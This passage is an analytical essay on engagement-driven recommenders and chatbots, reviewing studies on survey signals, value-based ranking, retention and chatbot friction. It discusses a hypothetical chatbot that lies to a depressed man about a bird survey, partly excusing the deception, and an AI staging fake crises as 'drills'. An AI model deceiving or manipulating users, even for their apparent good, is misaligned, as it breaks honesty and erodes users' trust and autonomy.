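People pay for invented dangers when they buy thrillers, so invention can't be wrong in itself. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) helps identify what might be wrong. He imagines an experience machine that could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thinks most of us would refuse to plug in for life. He argues that we want to do certain things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

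The refusal may partly reflect a dislike of change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, roughly half preferred to stay. Still, everyone in Nozick's example knows what the machine is before choosing, and Brooks never had that choice.

Nick Bostrom argues in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that if machines could do everything better than people, many of our present purposes would disappear, and we might need artificial ones. Golf already provides one. Nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, and there are easier ways to get it there, but a player who accepts the goal and the rules has something to strive for, even while knowing that the purpose is made up.

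A chatbot that runs a role-playing game is in the same position. It threatens the players' village with a dragon, and the dragon holds their attention for hours. The first five premises could all be true of this chatbot without it doing anything wrong, because the players asked for a dragon and know it's fictional. It could still misuse the story, for instance by ending every scene on a cliffhanger to keep them up past midnight. It also has to make sure the players stay aware that it's a game. One of the people Moore and colleagues studied began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

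An unannounced fire drill is harder to defend, because it works only if people are deceived. For five minutes, office staff think that their building may be on fire. Most would accept this because they know that drills happen, the drill is for their own safety, and somebody soon tells them the truth. An AI could run a drill on the same terms, but someone outside its control should have a record of every drill beforehand. Otherwise, an AI caught staging a crisis could always claim that it had been running a drill.

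Suppose a chatbot tells a depressed man that a team of scientists needs him to count the birds in his local park each morning, but no such team exists. He starts getting up at six, gets to know the other birdwatchers, and after a year he is well.

This is manipulation on Noggle's account, even though it helped the man. Nozick's first point also applies, since the man wanted to help the scientists and only felt as if he had. But much of what he gained is real, including his health and his friends. If he learns the truth, he may laugh about it, or he may conclude that nobody ever needed him, which is a dangerous thought for someone who has been depressed. The chatbot would have to keep lying to protect him from that thought.

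The lie was probably unnecessary as well. Real bird surveys need volunteers, and therapists treat depression by openly planning such activities with their patients. If either would have got him out of bed, the chatbot deceived him only to avoid the trouble of finding an honest alternative. If he had refused every honest offer and was in serious danger, the deception would be much easier to excuse. Even then, the chatbot should move him to a real survey as soon as he could manage it, and tell him what it had done once he was well enough to hear it.

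## Ranking and training for something other than engagement

The chatbot that invented a bird survey was trying to help a man recover, not to hold his attention. Designers could also give real systems aims other than engagement, but only ones they can measure. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, Netflix's early recommender used the star ratings that people gave to films. It was hard to get people to rate everything they watched or read, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, which users supply without being asked. With most alternatives to engagement, designers also get too few answers from users.

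### Asking whether a post was worth the time

A platform can ask a small random sample of users a question about a post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer and gives that prediction a weight in the value model, alongside likes and replies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where staff from seven large platforms shared their experience. Five of the seven were already using surveys about individual posts.

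In the example at the start, a like had a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, so the angry post came first. Suppose the company also predicts whether the user would say a post was "worth my time", and gives that prediction a weight of 2.

| Post | Old score | Chance of "worth my time" | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to article | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.15 + 1.40 = 1.55 |
| Friend's news | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 + 1.20 = 1.50 |
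| Angry political post | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05 |

The order reverses, even though a reply still counts as much as ten likes. With a survey weight below 0.875, the angry post would have stayed on top. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses surveys while giving them too little weight to change the ranking.

Real predictions are closer together than these. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. A model this inaccurate should keep its predictions close to the average. If the three predictions were half as far apart (0.60, 0.55 and 0.35), the friend's news would come first with 1.40 and the other two posts would tie at 1.35. Doubling the survey weight to 4 would restore the order in the table.

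Even weak predictions can be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began using predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" in its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Surveys are harder for outsiders to game than likes, because the platform chooses respondents at random. The company can game them more easily, because it chooses the wording. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get different answers, so the company can try out questions until one favours the posts it wants to promote. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That was arguably a good cause, but a company could use the same method to find a question that favours whatever people watch longest.

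Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) says that a survey-based model raised engagement, retention and satisfaction together. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the survey question is "How well does this video match your interests?" Someone following a celebrity divorce could honestly give a video five out of five and still regret spending the evening watching. A question about interests may avoid a conflict with engagement partly because it doesn't measure regret.

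### Letting users choose the values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people say in general terms what they want from a feed. GPT-4o rated posts on the same 19 human values that Epstein's study used, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score was the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value.

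Suppose a user sets "caring" and "equality" to 1 and everything else to 0. Her friend's news might get 5 for caring, and the how-to article 1. If the angry post attacks a cut to disability benefits, it might get 2 for caring and 6 for equality, and would rank first with a total of 8. The ratings measure which values a post supports, not how angrily it supports them. Writers could also learn which phrases the model rates as caring.

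The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In the first experiment, 141 X users saw pairs of feeds drawn from their own "For You" posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The figure was about 90% for caring, but people did no better than chance with "respect", defined as avoiding upsetting or harming others.

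In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. The sliders therefore make a noticeable difference, though a modest one when people combine values. The experiments didn't measure which feed people preferred, and each person used the sliders in only one session.

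The value-ranked order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also have almost no correlation with X's order, so the figure is weak evidence about X's ranking.

A common objection to stated preferences is that people will ask for posts that agree with them. In Milli's re-ranking, most of the improvement came from removing posts from the other side. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia found something more encouraging in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026). They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 a minute to scroll through eight posts, then ten coins to divide among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They interviewed 20 people who had engaged with low-quality news but given it at most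 one coin.

Each of the 20 participants chose one of three invented young people (a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a conservative), listed the values that should guide that person's feed, and built the feed from 15 real Facebook posts. They mostly put trustworthy sources at the top. They found their feeds more satisfying than one ordered by total engagement, and the feeds had about as wide a political mix.

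Milli's participants said what they wanted more of, while Kim and colleagues asked people to choose what somebody else should see from a set of posts balanced in advance. People may be more broad-minded when choosing for someone else, so the objection still applies to a "show me more like this" button. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can turn a value up or down, which would stop people from filtering out opposing values entirely but would also override some of their choices.

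### Return visits over several months

A company could also rank for whether people are still using the service months later. Return visits are a form of engagement, so this changes the time scale more than the aim, but it can still change what ranks highest. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like higher engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

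Retention responds slowly to ranking changes. On social media, according to the same paper, a ranking change takes around a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the rest of the effect arrives at the same rate, a two-week test would capture about 28% of the eventual effect and a three-month test about 88%. The tests that decide whether a feature launches typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

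Retention is also hard to include in a post's score, because no single post brings a user back months later. Platforms instead look for immediate actions that predict a return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest ranked images partly by how likely users were to save and revisit them. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. These clicks are close to what the system was trained to predict, so the increase is weaker evidence that people got more out of Pinterest.

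Staff at the workshop thought that actions that take effort or intention, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, predicted retention better than quick taps. But people also write long comments when they are furious. The flattering GPT-4o update also reportedly did well on return visits.

### Approval afterwards

In 2018, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, compares such content to a "car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today. The obvious remedy is to ask people afterwards whether they liked what they saw and reward the system according to their answers.

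Some platforms ask users about their last visit when they next open the app, so one answer has to cover an evening of perhaps 200 videos. A company can train a model to predict that answer from what the user was shown and use the prediction in ranking, or it can use the answers only to choose between versions of the ranking system. The second option is simpler but needs enormous samples. Participants in the workshop agreed that most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little to detect. Even Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%.

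Asking at the start of the next visit also misses everyone who never comes back. If 90 of 100 users are happy and a new ranking drives away the other ten, approval rises from 90% to 100%. A system may even gain approval by changing the person who gives it, as happened to Bob. The penalty on preference shifts is meant to prevent this.

### What it costs to steer a feed

Users can also try to teach an engagement-maximising system what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how far ahead they have to plan for this to be worthwhile. In its example, a listener wants calm music while she works. Suppose a calm track is worth 10 points to her and a track by her favourite singer, which distracts her, is worth 8. The service gains more from the singer's tracks, which keep her listening twice as long, and it plays them by default because enough other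 users want them.

If she refuses the singer's track, she loses 8 points now. Once the service takes the hint, she gains 2 points on each later recommendation. It takes four of those to break even, so she must plan over more than five recommendations in all. In general, her horizon has to be longer than

b / (b − a)

where b is the value of what she wants and a the value of what tempts her. If the singer's track were worth 9.9 points, she would have to plan over more than 100 recommendations, but she would also lose very little by giving up. A long horizon shows that steering is hard, which is different from showing that a failure to steer does much harm.

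A button for expressing disinterest makes steering easier. Suppose pressing it takes 1 point of effort. Pressing it signals her preference, so she can accept nearly half of the singer's tracks and calm music will still be the better choice for the service. She now gets about 3 points at the first step (half of 8, minus 1) instead of the 0 she got by refusing outright, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

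The model assumes that the service notices the signal and responds in its own interest. This may not always happen, since the European Commission has provisionally found that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while. Few people use such controls anyway. Cunningham and colleagues put use at a few percent at most on most platforms, apart from following accounts. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on their posts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default.

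Few users complain, but their complaints can improve the ranking for everyone. In 2022 Facebook used taps on the "X" in the corner of posts to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding that prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. But organised groups also report and block opponents' posts to push them down the ranking, so some platforms limit how much these signals affect it or give less weight to signals from users they don't trust.

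### Making chatbots harder to use

A chatbot can protect its users' interests by requiring more effort from them. For *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, each of which hindered the user in some way. Twenty-four people wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each version, another with an ordinary chatbot and another with no help. They rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own, from 1 to 5.

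| Condition | What the writer had to do | Sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Ask for text | 2.0 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.0 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 3.0 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 3.4 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get about half as many back | 3.9 |
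| Elenchus | Answer the chatbot's questions, since it gave no answers | 4.3 |
| No chatbot | Write alone | 4.7 |

All six versions increased people's workload as well as their sense of ownership. With Elenchus, people later recalled 78% of what they had written, compared with 38% with the ordinary chatbot. But they recalled 88% of what they wrote alone, and writing alone was faster on average than using any of the six. On these measures, writing alone was the better choice for a task this short. Chen and Gero didn't measure the quality of the paragraphs, and a questioning chatbot might be more useful for an essay the writer couldn't write alone.

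Some people got round the obstacles. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the chatbot's own earlier text. Others disliked the questions because they already knew what they wanted to argue and needed facts. Several wanted to switch the friction on and off depending on the task.

Friction doesn't necessarily reduce engagement either. People sent an average of 6.0 messages to the chatbot that replied in single sentences, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary one. A company that counted messages would consider this a success, whether or not anyone had learned more.

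### Who chooses the aim

Sliders give users only partial control over the values used to rank posts. Psychologists drew up the list of 19 values, a language model labels the posts that express them, and the company sets the sliders' starting positions. If people use sliders as rarely as they use other controls, those starting positions will determine what almost everyone sees.

Good aims can also conflict. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment with two alternatives to engagement ranking. A "bridging" algorithm brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, while an "intelligence" algorithm made people's factual judgements more accurate. A platform that wanted both would have to decide how much agreement to trade for accuracy.

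The Prosocial Ranking Challenge raises a similar problem. Stray and colleagues found that its alternative rankings made people warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, and raised their general trust in others by 1.7 points out of 100. Many people would welcome the added trust and the warmth towards the other party. But whether people should feel cooler towards their own party is a political question, and a platform that adopted these rankings would be deciding it for millions of users without asking them.

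Ranking by engagement is also a choice about which values to promote. In the X feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured, the two values expressed most strongly were pleasure and novelty, and values concerned with other people were much weaker. A company that changes the ranking replaces one set of priorities with another, and it should at least publish the new priorities and let outsiders test their effects.

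### Whether companies would lose users

Companies have good reason to fear that some ranking changes will reduce use of their platforms. Several platforms told the workshop that users they had kept on chronological feeds for long periods spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it, and that these effects lasted for months or years. In one Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.

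Results look better when a company keeps its engagement predictions and adds a measure of quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change.

Facebook ran something like the reverse experiment, removing some of the quality measures from a random group's feeds. Removing the measures against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements had the largest effect. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Either experiment would have led to the wrong conclusion if it had been stopped after a few weeks.

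These are only two cases, and the YouTube figures come from one of its own executives. Companies have little reason to publicise a quality measure that permanently lost them users. Still, the cases show that a short-term loss can reverse. The six-week trial in which hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by 9% might have ended too early to show a recovery, since YouTube's watch time took between three weeks and three months to recover.

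The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found small losses on Facebook and Reddit and a small gain on X, and Stray and colleagues think it ran long enough for people to adjust. Diverse Approval was the exception, making no significant difference on Facebook or Reddit and reducing time on X. Because results differed by platform, each company would have to run its own test.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that people may have reported slightly worse experiences partly because the team had no chance to test the rankings on users and improve them. Some team members are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would offer such feeds on Bluesky. Users there could switch back whenever they liked, unlike the trial's participants, who had agreed to use whichever ranking they were given.
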